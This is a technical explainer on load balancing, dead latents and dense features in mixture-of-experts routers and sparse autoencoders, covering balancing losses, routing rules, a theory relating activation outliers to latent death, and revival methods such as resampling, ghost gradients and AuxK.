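# Load balancing, dead units and dense features in mixture-of-experts models and sparse autoencoders

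## Latents, experts and how often each is used

Mixture-of-experts layers and sparse autoencoders both contain many units and use only a few of them on each input. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer is a part of a language model made up of parallel sub-networks, called experts. It runs each piece of text through only a few of them, so the model can have many more parameters than it uses at any one time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for studying a model after training. It rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, or latent, will stand for something a person can describe.

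During training, some latents and experts often drop out of use while others become active almost all the time. Engineers counter this with balancing constraints, which are loss terms, quotas, biases or restarts that push units towards a chosen distribution of use. These constraints can also change what a unit represents, which matters to anyone who wants to understand a model by examining its units one at a time.

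### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one list of numbers per token, called the activation vector. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the layers pass information through a running total of these vectors called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this total as the input embedding plus the outputs of all earlier attention modules and feed-forward blocks. Attention moves information between positions in the text, while a feed-forward block transforms each position separately.

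A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in Korean". Neurons often don't correspond one-to-one with features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one describable property is called monosemantic.

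One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the activation space instead of a neuron. The small networks trained in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) do this. A space of d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so with more than d features, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of another. The overlap is tolerable when features are sparse. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the interference is then rare and small, and a nonlinear decoder can suppress it, though this shrinks the true values somewhat.

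Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it, as a counterexample from Bricken and colleagues shows. Their example has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Sharing the neuron between two features therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition.

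### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to undo the packing. Take an activation vector x with d numbers and a dictionary of n latents, where n is usually much larger than d. The encoder computes one activation per latent, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

z = σ(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each latent i has one row of W_enc, which detects it, and one column of W_dec, which is the direction it contributes. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

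Designs differ mainly in the activation function σ, which decides which latents stay on.

A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This alone does not make z sparse, so the loss includes an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the activations. Because the penalty grows with the size of each activation, it also pulls every active latent towards zero.

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and zeroes the rest. It needs no sparsity penalty, because the designer sets the number of active latents directly.

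A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold θ. Values below θ become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) motivate this in *Jumping Ahead* with a latent whose input is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU lets the low values through as false positives. Lowering the bias removes them but also understates every true value, whereas a threshold removes them and leaves the true values intact. Their loss adds a penalty of λ for each active latent, however large its activation. Because the number of active latents changes in jumps, it has no ordinary gradient, so they train θ with an approximate gradient that is nonzero only when an input lands in a narrow window around the threshold.

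### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward block with N parallel ones, E₁ to E_N. A router, which in the standard design is one matrix W_r, scores the experts for each token. In the notation of Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, the scores h(x) = W_r x pass through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities pᵢ(x) that sum to 1. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs:

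y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), over the selected experts i

Fedus and colleagues set k to 1, but larger values are now common. A survey by Li (2026), *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, lists 384 routed experts with 8 active per token in Kimi K2, 128 with 8 active in Qwen3-235B-A22B, and 128 with 4 active in GPT-OSS-120B. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them for each token.

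The router resembles an SAE encoder in that both multiply the activation vector by a matrix and keep the highest scores. But an active latent can only add some amount of one fixed direction, whereas an expert is a network with a million or more parameters that can return a different vector for every token it receives. Their training also differs. An SAE is trained on the activations of a finished model, so the features it is meant to recover already occur at particular frequencies, while the experts and router are trained together with the rest of the model, and no division of labour exists before training.

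### Firing frequency and load

The firing frequency of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, which equals the sum of all firing frequencies. The load of an expert is its share of all token assignments, so loads sum to 1. If each token goes to k experts, an expert with load f processes a fraction kf of the tokens. Dividing a latent's firing frequency by L0 gives its share of all activations, which is directly comparable to an expert's load.

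A latent is counted as dead if it has not fired over a long fixed window of tokens, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 million. This cut-off is a convention, and some latents counted as dead may still fire, but very rarely. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has roughly a 37 percent chance of not firing in a window of that length.

A dense latent fires on more than about 10 percent of tokens, the threshold also used in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). Few latents are dense. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that they made up less than 0.06 percent of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80. Even a small group can account for much of L0, since fifty latents that each fire on 20 percent of tokens contribute 10 to it. The median latent fires far less often, on 0.43 percent of tokens in a TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 (*Features that Make a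 Difference*, 2024).

The average expert is used far more often than the average latent, so the 10 percent mark for latents does not suit experts. With 8 of 128 experts active per token, the average expert processes 6.25 percent of tokens, whereas in a dictionary of 131,072 latents with an L0 of 32, the average latent fires on 0.024 percent.

### Sparsity is not balance

L0 fixes the sum of the firing frequencies but not how they divide among the latents. With 1,000 latents and an L0 of 10, every latent might fire on 1 percent of tokens, or ten latents might fire on every token while the other 990 never fire. Both dictionaries are equally sparse, a TopK rule with k = 10 permits both, and an L0 penalty is the same for both. But the second barely works as a dictionary, because it describes every token with the same ten directions. A layer can also be perfectly balanced without being sparse,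 if every unit is active on every token.

Something close to the lopsided case occurs in practice. Gao and colleagues reasoned that an SAE could learn the k directions that explain the most variance and leave them on, and that this would become competitive as k approached the width of the activation vector. They looked for this in GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, by averaging the firing frequencies of the 768 densest latents. Many dense latents appeared from about k = 256, and especially at k = 512. At k = 512, adding latents reduced reconstruction error much less, and the latents were noticeably harder to interpret, though Gao and colleagues call the observation about interpretability anecdotal.

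At ordinary sparsity, SAEs with the same L0 can still differ in how often their latents fire, though the differences are milder. *Features that Make a Difference* compared several SAE designs at an L0 of 32. One variant, which uses the language model's gradients, had a median frequency of 0.24 percent, lower than TopK's. It had fewer latents above 1 percent than TopK but more above 10 percent.

### One number for imbalance

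A single quantity measures how unevenly any set of units shares its work. Let N units have loads fᵢ that sum to 1. The mean load is 1/N and the variance is (1/N) Σ fᵢ² − 1/N². The coefficient of variation, CV, is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so its square is the variance multiplied by N². This gives

N Σ fᵢ² = 1 + CV²

For four experts with loads 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squares sum to 0.52, and multiplying by four gives 2.08. Uniform loads of 0.25 give 1. Dividing N by this value gives an effective number of units, here 4 / 2.08, or about 1.9, so the layer is as concentrated as one that splits its tokens evenly between roughly two experts. For the 1,000 latents above, the even dictionary scores 1, while the lopsided one scores 100, the highest value possible at that L0, and has ten effective latents.

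The squared CV was an early balancing loss. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) applied it to the experts' summed router weights and to a smoothed estimate of their loads. They trained a language model with 256 experts, four active per token, with and without these losses. Without them, the CV of the load was 3.01 and the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load, or more than a quarter of all tokens. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 39.8 without the losses and between 35.6 and 35.7 with either or both.

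By the identity, a CV of 3.01 corresponds to a score of about 10, or about 25 effective experts out of 256. In the same study, a balanced model with only 32 experts reached a perplexity of 39.7, almost the same as the unbalanced model with 256. The agreement may be partly luck, but it is consistent with the idle experts contributing almost nothing.

Most later systems use a different form. Training works by gradients, and the number of tokens that an expert receives is a count, which has none. Fedus and colleagues therefore replace one of the two factors in fᵢ² with a smooth quantity:

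loss = α N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert over the batch, and α sets the strength of the loss. Switch Transformers tested values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main training objective. The gradient flows only through Pᵢ and is weighted by fᵢ, so the loss most strongly discourages routing to the experts that already get the most tokens.

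When Pᵢ matches fᵢ, the sum is exactly 1 + CV² and uniform routing minimises it, but the two can differ. If the router gives expert 1 a probability of 0.26 on every token and the other three about 0.247 each, then with k = 1 every token goes to expert 1. N Σ fᵢ² is then 4, the worst possible value, but N Σ fᵢPᵢ is only 1.04. The loss can even fall below 1. If the router has this slight preference on 70 percent of tokens and splits the rest equally among the other three experts, giving the chosen expert a probability of 1, the loads are again 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, but N Σ fᵢPᵢ is about 0.84. A low value of the standard loss is therefore weaker evidence of balance than a direct count of the loads.

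### Who selects whom

Changing the selection rule can guarantee balance, which a loss only encourages. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats SAEs and MoE routers as versions of one matching problem. The scores for a batch form a table with one row per token and one column per unit, and the total number of matches is fixed. Selection rules then differ only in where in the table they look for the highest scores. The table below has four tokens, four units and a budget of four matches.

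| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Token B | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Token C | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Token D | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Taking the best score in each row sends every token to unit 1, so the imbalance score N Σ fᵢ² is 4. This rule is called token choice, and TopK SAEs and ordinary routers use it. It gives each token the same number of units but doesn't limit how many tokens a unit gets.

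Taking the best score in each column gives every unit exactly one token. Units 1 and 2 both get token A, unit 3 gets C and unit 4 gets D. This rule guarantees an imbalance score of 1, but it leaves token B without a unit. Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAE and the Expert Choice router in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2022) both use this rule. In the router, each expert takes nc/e tokens, where n is the number of tokens in the batch, e the number of experts and c the average number of experts per token. Feature Choice can also give every latent the same quota, or it can set quotas with a curve that gives common latents more tokens than rare ones.

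Taking the four highest scores anywhere in the table selects 9, 8, 7 and 6. Token A gets two units, B and C get one each, D gets none, and units 3 and 4 are unused. The imbalance score is 2.5. Ayonrinde calls this selection rule Mutual Choice, and *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses nearly the same one. It lets difficult tokens have more latents than easy ones while the average stays fixed, but it does nothing to keep units in use.

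All of these rules assume that a larger score marks a more important match. Ayonrinde states this assumption and notes that latents may have different natural scales, so a small activation of one may matter more than a large activation of another. Selecting by column or over the whole table also makes one token's result depend on the other tokens in the batch. This is awkward for models that generate text one token at a time, and Li gives it as a reason Expert Choice has not replaced token choice in those models. Models that process many positions at once avoid this difficulty, and *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies Expert Choice to them.

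### Two reasons to balance

The first reason for balancing is hardware. Large MoE models place their experts on different chips, and each training step takes as long as the busiest chip. Memory is also limited. Fedus and colleagues give each expert a fixed number of slots, equal to the tokens per expert under even routing times a capacity factor. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and a factor of 1.2, each expert has 300 slots. If the router sends 70 percent of the tokens to the first expert and 10 percent to each of the others, the first expert receives 700 tokens but can process only 300. The other 400 are dropped, which means they skip the layer and continue unchanged along the residual stream. The remaining experts each run with 200 empty slots. Zhou and colleagues found that some experts in token-choice routers exceeded their capacity by 20 to 40 percent, and that training steps were 20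 percent slower with an earlier top-2 router than with their own. With their balancing loss, Fedus and colleagues usually dropped fewer than 1 percent of tokens.

This concern is much weaker for SAEs, where an active latent requires only one vector addition, but it does arise at the largest scale. Gao and colleagues split their 16-million-latent dictionary into 512 parts and capped the number of active latents each part could contribute, using a capacity factor of 2.

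The second reason is that unused units waste capacity in both kinds of model. An expert that receives no tokens takes up memory but adds nothing to the model's predictions, as the perplexities reported by Shazeer and colleagues suggest. For SAEs, Gao and colleagues report that dead latents make reconstruction substantially worse and waste computation. Bricken and colleagues restarted dead latents during training because this let a dictionary of a given size represent more features.

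Neither reason for balancing load concerns whether a person can understand a unit. A router that assigned tokens at random would keep every chip equally busy and every expert in training, but its experts would not specialise in any subject. Li notes that a low CV is good for throughput but need not mean that the experts have specialised usefully. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a large balancing loss may leave experts under-specialised by favouring even but less effective routing.

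## Why latents die

The share of dead latents varies widely between SAEs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2 percent of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35 percent in the one with 4 million and 65 percent in the one with 34 million. Small SAEs have dead latents too, and *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20 percent in standard ReLU SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents.

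The share of latents that die depends as much on the model under study as on the size of the dictionary. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same SAE configuration on many models. They found that almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72 percent were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. On the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from 20 to 80 percent depending on the layer.

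### No activation, no gradient

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when that weight changes slightly. When a latent is off, the gradients of its weights are zero. Latent i affects the reconstruction only through the product of its activation zᵢ and its decoder direction, so changing the direction has no effect when zᵢ is zero. Changing the encoder row changes the pre-activation, the encoder's value before it applies σ, but a small change does not switch the latent on. An L1 penalty adds no gradient either, because the activation stays at zero.

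A latent that is off on every token keeps the same weights indefinitely. It can become active again only if other parameters change, such as the shared bias b_pre or the encoder rows of the latents that outrank it.

Rarely active latents learn slowly for the same reason. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens gets a gradient about once in 2,400 batches. Adam, a common optimiser, can make this worse because it sets the size of each step from running averages of past gradients, which go out of date while a latent is inactive. When the latent does fire, the step can be so large that the latent stops firing again, as Simon and colleagues and *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) both describe.

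Latents fall silent in four main ways:

- The pre-activation is negative on every token, which Simon and colleagues call dead-by-ReLU.
- The pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the k largest, which they call dead-by-TopK. Something similar happens in a JumpReLU SAE when a latent stays below its threshold.
- The sparsity penalty pushes down a latent that fired at the start of training.
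- The latent still fires, but so rarely that it is dead in practice.

Permanently negative pre-activations and lost rankings can both be present before the first training step.

### A constant offset in the activations

Simon and colleagues traced much of the difference between models to a few dimensions of the activation vector that are large and nearly constant across tokens. Let μ be the mean activation vector. The biases start at zero, so the initial pre-activation of latent i, with encoder row wᵢ, is

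wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The term wᵢ · μ is a shift that is the same for every token, and wᵢ · (x − μ) is the signal, which depends on the input.

Suppose one dimension always has a value of about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder weight of +0.01 on the large dimension raises a latent's pre-activation by about 10, and a weight of −0.01 lowers it by about 10. Encoder rows start with length 1, so the other dimensions together add variation with a standard deviation of only about 1, which almost never offsets a shift of 10. The latent with the positive weight fires on every input, and the one with the negative weight never fires. Only latents with a weight close to zero on the large dimension respond to the content of the input.

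The outlier ratio γ measures how strong this effect is:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖s‖

Here s is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations, and the bars denote vector length. A high γ means shifts are large compared with signals. The offset can be spread across several dimensions, because γ depends on μ only through its length.

### Death rates from γ

Simon and colleagues derive the share of latents that are dead at initialisation from γ. The dot product of a random unit vector in d dimensions with a fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d, so shifts vary across latents with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. A latent's signal varies across tokens with a standard deviation of about ‖s‖/√d.

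Over N tokens, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Above that level, the expected number of tokens is less than one. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. A latent whose shift lies below −C‖s‖/√d will thus stay negative on all N tokens, and the fraction of latents with such a shift is

P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

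The dimension d cancels, so the same formula applies to narrow and wide models.

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also reach the top k out of n on at least one token. When γ is large, shifts differ so much between latents that signals hardly change the ranking, and nearly the same k latents come out on top every time. The level to beat is then almost fixed. It lies t_k standard deviations above the average shift, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n), because only a fraction k/n of shifts are higher. Replacing zero with this level gives

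P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This rate includes the latents with permanently negative pre-activations, since they never reach the top k either.

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 5, C/γ is 0.85, so the two rates are Φ(−0.85) ≈ 20 percent and Φ(1.57) ≈ 94 percent. At γ = 15, C/γ is 0.28 and the rates rise to about 39 and 98 percent.

| γ | Negative on every token | Never in the top k | Latents that ever fire, out of 8,192 |
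|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | about 135 |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

In the limit, a latent's pre-activation is ever positive only if its shift is positive, which is true of half the latents. The 64 latents with the largest shifts take every place in the top k. The number of test tokens matters little. With a window of 10 million tokens, C rises to 5.20, and the rates at γ = 5 fall only to 15 and 92 percent.

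The derivation assumes random encoder rows of length 1, zero biases, independent tokens and normally distributed signals. The TopK formula is also accurate only when γ is fairly large (above about 3 in synthetic tests). Both formulas describe an untrained SAE, and training can revive some dead latents.

### Testing the formulas

The synthetic tests used 50-dimensional vectors built from 100 known directions, with five active at a time, plus a constant offset in one dimension. The share of dead latents rose with every increase in γ. It followed the same curves when Simon and colleagues kept the offset fixed and reduced the variation instead, which indicates that the ratio of offset to variation matters, not just the offset's size.

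They then measured 454 model-layer pairs from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put all cases in the same order, was 0.82 between γ and the measured death rate for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK, without any fitted parameters.

A rank correlation tests the order of the layers and is weak evidence that the predicted percentages are right. The predictions are too high on some layers because the signals have heavier tails than a normal distribution. On layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 samples was typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. The formula counts a latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations as dead, but on that layer such a latent fires on a few tokens. The worst-affected layers of ESM3 and ESM2-650M, another protein model, had 5 to 15 percent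 fewer dead-by-ReLU latents than predicted.

The result also depends on how γ is computed. Simon and colleagues first rescale every token's vector to the same length. Rescaling doesn't change which latents rank highest on a token, but it stops large differences in length between tokens from inflating s and making γ look too small. Without it, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, which has the wrong sign.

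Only 87 of the 454 pairs come from text models, and those models are all small by current standards. Simon and colleagues could reach zero dead latents by the end of training for every language model on which they trained SAEs. The evidence that γ explains why latents stay dead is therefore much stronger for protein and vision models than for large language models.

### Variance in too few directions

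The formulas also assume that the pre-activations of different latents vary by similar amounts. This assumption fails when the model's activations vary along only a few directions. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 4 of the 4,096 principal components account for 99 percent of the variance, which is an extreme case. (Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data varies along each.) Latents whose encoder rows align with those few directions have pre-activations that vary widely, so they fill the top k. The pre-activations of the other latents barely vary, so those latents almost never reach the top k.

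Subtracting the mean removes every shift, but in Evo1 it lowered the share of dead latents at initialisation only from 96 to 73 percent. About 58 percent were still dead after training. Simon and colleagues tested whether uneven variance was responsible by gradually evening out the variances of the components. The number of dead latents fell steadily and reached zero well before the variances were equal.

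Whether a latent dies depends only partly on its own variance. Live latents in Evo1 had 2.9 times the median variance of dead ones, but the two groups overlapped. A weaker latent sometimes outranks a stronger one if it peaks on different tokens, but never if both follow the same pattern, because they then peak on the same tokens.

A common measure of this concentration is the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the activations use. For the Evo1 layer it is about 3. Simon and colleagues suggest that dead latents become a problem when the effective rank falls below about 2 percent of the number of dimensions, but this threshold is only a rough guide. After subtracting the mean, they found 21 percent of latents dead on a layer of ESM3 whose effective rank was 1.44 percent of its dimensions, but only 2 percent dead on a layer of the vision model DINOv2-L where it was 1.30 percent.

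Wang and colleagues found a milder version in language models. They compute effective rank from standard deviations instead of variances, which gives higher values. By this measure, attention outputs use about 60 percent of the available dimensions, and the residual stream about 90 percent. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, 80 percent of latents were dead in an SAE trained on attention outputs and 46 percent in one trained on the residual stream. Raising L0 to 128 reduced these shares to 26 and 0.1 percent, while doubling the dictionary at an L0 of 32 increased them to 87 and 61 percent. This is consistent with the TopK formula, in which t_k rises with n and falls with k.

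Effective rank cannot explain all of these results. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, 3,611 and 3,634, yet at an L0 of 32 the SAE for layer 23 had only 0.3 percent dead latents. A difference in offset might explain some of this gap, since Wang and colleagues subtract the mean before computing effective rank, which removes the offset. They do not establish the causal mechanism.

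### The sparsity penalty

Geometry at initialisation does not explain the Claude 3 Sonnet figures either. Those three SAEs use a ReLU and take the same activations as input, so γ is the same for each. The ReLU formula does not depend on dictionary size, so it gives the same death rate for all three, but the observed rate rose from 2 to 65 percent.

The L1 penalty offers a more plausible explanation. Suppose the other active latents leave an error r on some token, and a further latent has a decoder direction v of length 1. Switching it on with activation z changes the squared error by −2z(v · r) + z² and adds λz to the penalty. For small z, this lowers the total loss only if

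v · r > λ/2

A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to most errors, so an untrained latent usually fails this test. Whenever it fires, the gradient reduces its activation. If it stops firing before its direction becomes useful, it stays inactive.

The condition also becomes harder to meet as the other latents improve, because r shrinks. This agrees with Barez and colleagues' explanation that once some latents capture the common patterns, it is hard for the remaining ones to become useful. A larger dictionary has more of these remaining latents.

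Simon and colleagues isolated the penalty's effect with a ReLU SAE on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They removed the offset first, so no latents were dead at the start. With the strongest of four penalties, about 80 percent were dead by the end.

### The ultralow-density cluster

Some latents still fire, but extremely rarely. Bricken and colleagues found that most latents in their widest dictionaries behaved this way and had no obvious interpretation. They called this group the ultralow-density cluster.

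Neel Nanda studied the cluster in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), using a dictionary of 16,384 latents for a one-layer language model. No latent was completely dead, but about 60 percent fired on fewer than 0.01 percent of tokens. Without these latents, the reconstruction preserved 91 percent of the model's performance, down from 92 percent.

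Almost all of the rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction. For 97.5 percent of them, the cosine similarity with the group's average was above 0.95, where 1 means an identical direction. On one input, 95 percent of them fired together. Their decoder directions had little in common. A second SAE with a different random seed produced almost the same encoder direction, which suggested to Nanda that the direction reflected something real in the language model. But he could not find a meaning for it, and when he forced the encoder rows to be perpendicular to this shared direction, a new cluster formed around another one.

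A commenter on the post proposed that these latents were still dying. A latent changes only when it fires, so the process slows down as the latent fires less often. The commenter also suggested that the encoder rows are similar because they converge on whichever direction leaves nearly all the data on the negative side. If that direction is unavailable, they can converge on another, which would explain the second cluster.

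Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan gave a more specific account in the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They found that the rare latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Their SAE subtracts a learned bias from its input, so each of these neurons contributes a nearly constant, nonzero value. A weight of the opposite sign turns that constant into a negative bias. Whenever the gradient lowers the latent's activation, it lowers the latent's actual bias and also strengthens these weights. All the failing latents receive the same constants, so their encoder rows point the same way. Their decoder directions remain close to random because the latents never learned a useful one.

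In Simon and colleagues' terms, training gives these latents a negative shift and removes most of their signal. On this account, the shared direction is a by-product of the L1 penalty and the constant part of the input, and it can recur across random seeds without representing a feature. The account fits Nanda's main observations, though Anthropic presented it as an early result.

The cluster also shows how much a reported death rate depends on the cut-off. Nanda's dictionary had no dead latents by a strict count, but 60 percent were dead by the cut-off Barez and colleagues give as an example, an activation rate of 0.01 percent. They advise adapting the cut-off to the case, and this one would be far too high for a very large dictionary. The 34-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active latents per token, so its average latent fired on less than 0.001 percent of tokens.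 A cut-off of 0.01 percent would therefore count at least 91 percent of its latents as dead, even if they were useful.

### What death costs interpretation

The most certain effect of dead latents is a smaller dictionary. The 34-million-latent SAE had only about 12 million live latents, and the 4-million-latent SAE had about 2.7 million. Making the dictionary eight times larger therefore produced only about four times as many live latents. On a layer of ESM3 where most latents died, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent tracked well. Enlarging the dictionary from 2,048 to 8,192 latents raised the count only from 61 to 73.

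One live latent may also end up covering several distinct features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example with two features, two latents and k = 1. The features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together. One latent fires for both and has the decoder output (½, ½), while the other is dead. The total error over the two features is 1, although a dictionary with one latent per feature would have an error of 0. Yet every gradient is zero, because the live latent's output is already the best compromise between the two features and the dead latent receives no training signal.

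Tang and colleagues prove that such stuck points exist for many ways of grouping features under shared latents, assuming that features rarely occur together. The proof does not show how often training ends at one of these points, so it shows only that latent death can lead to overcrowding, not that it usually does.

Wang and colleagues found no clear difference in consistency between live latents from two SAEs trained on attention outputs, an ordinary TopK SAE with many dead latents and one with an initialisation that leaves far fewer. They rated 50 randomly chosen live latents from each SAE on a five-point scale for how consistent the latent's activating examples were, without knowing which SAE it came from. Thirty latents from the ordinary SAE scored 4 or 5, compared with 31 from the other. With samples this small, the test could easily miss a difference of 15 percentage points.

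## Reviving dead latents and what revived latents represent

A latent that never fires gets no gradient, so the ordinary training loss cannot revive it directly. Some remedies reset dead latents or add a loss that trains them while they are off. Others change the starting conditions so that fewer latents die. Resetting or training a dead latent also requires choosing something for it to represent, and that choice can affect what the latent responds to once active.

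### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for latents that had not fired for many training steps. They reset these latents' encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. This method, called resampling, assumes that a badly reconstructed input contains something the dictionary lacks. After the reset, each latent responds to at least one kind of input and receives gradients again.

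A dead latent is reset to a whole activation vector, which normally contains several features. If a token is part of a Korean sentence, inside a quotation and in the name of a city, a latent reset to that token's vector initially responds to all three features, and only further training can separate them.

Resampling can work well in small SAEs. Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run when they trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, and the resulting SAEs had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer. But in January 2024, Anthropic reported that very large SAEs could easily have more than 50 percent dead latents even with resampling.

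### Ghost gradients

The same update introduced ghost gradients, a loss term that trains dead latents continuously:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the error e = x − x̂.
2. Run only the latents that have not fired for 2 million tokens, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of e.
4. Compute the squared error between e and this output.
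5. Rescale the result to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

The exponential is always positive and increasing, so a latent gets a gradient even when its pre-activation is negative. Because the combined output is shorter than the error, the gradient tends to raise pre-activations until the latents fire. Anthropic found that few latents, and often none, stayed dead. These SAEs performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents, but training took about twice the compute.

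Anthropic's view of ghost gradients changed within two months. In February, it reported that a bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so the extra loss had trained the whole dictionary. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, which suggests that some of the original benefit came from giving all latents a better start rather than from reviving dead ones. Ghost gradients had also made little difference in initial experiments on larger models. In March, Anthropic reported that they no longer gave a meaningful improvement after other changes to training.

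Anthropic's April 2024 recipe used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1 percent of latents were dead at the end of training. It initialized each encoder row to equal its decoder direction and raised the L1 penalty from zero over the first 5 percent of steps. The gradual increase lets latents learn useful directions before the penalty pushes their activations down. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also had no trouble with dead latents in L1 SAEs when they raised the penalty gradually in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial data with known features.

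Anthropic had used the recipe for dictionaries of up to several million latents, with a low death rate. But the 34-million-latent SAE that Templeton and colleagues described a month later had 65 percent dead latents.

### AuxK

Gao and colleagues also trained dead latents on the leftover error, but with a simpler loss called AuxK. A latent enters the dead pool after 10 million tokens without firing. For each token, the k_aux dead latents with the highest pre-activations produce a reconstruction ê of the error e. The full loss is

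loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" usually sets k_aux to 512 and α to 1/32. It chooses k_aux as a power of two near half the width of the activation vector, and reports that training was not very sensitive to either setting. AuxK adds only about 10 percent to training compute, because the SAE has already computed the dead latents' pre-activations.

Suppose a single dead latent has activation z and a decoder direction v of length 1. The auxiliary error is ‖e − zv‖². Gradient descent on this error turns v towards e, and increases z as long as v · e is larger than z. The latent only has to rank highly among the dead latents to get this gradient, even if it ranks low among all latents. Once its pre-activation is high enough to enter the ordinary top k, it fires and is no longer dead.

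In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90 percent of latents died when nothing was done to prevent it. In their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, which used AuxK, 7 percent were dead. These figures do not come from a controlled comparison, and the large SAE also used initialization to prevent dead latents. Its encoder rows started parallel to the decoder directions, and b_pre started at a central point of the activations. Starting b_pre there removes most of any constant offset, which is the problem AuxK handles worst.

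### Why AuxK misses latents that start dead

Simon and colleagues studied AuxK on synthetic data, where they could set γ, the ratio of the constant offset to the variation between tokens. Their version applies a ReLU to the dead latents before computing ê, so a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token contributes nothing to ê and gets no gradient from AuxK. AuxK does give a gradient to dead latents that have positive pre-activations but never reach the top k.

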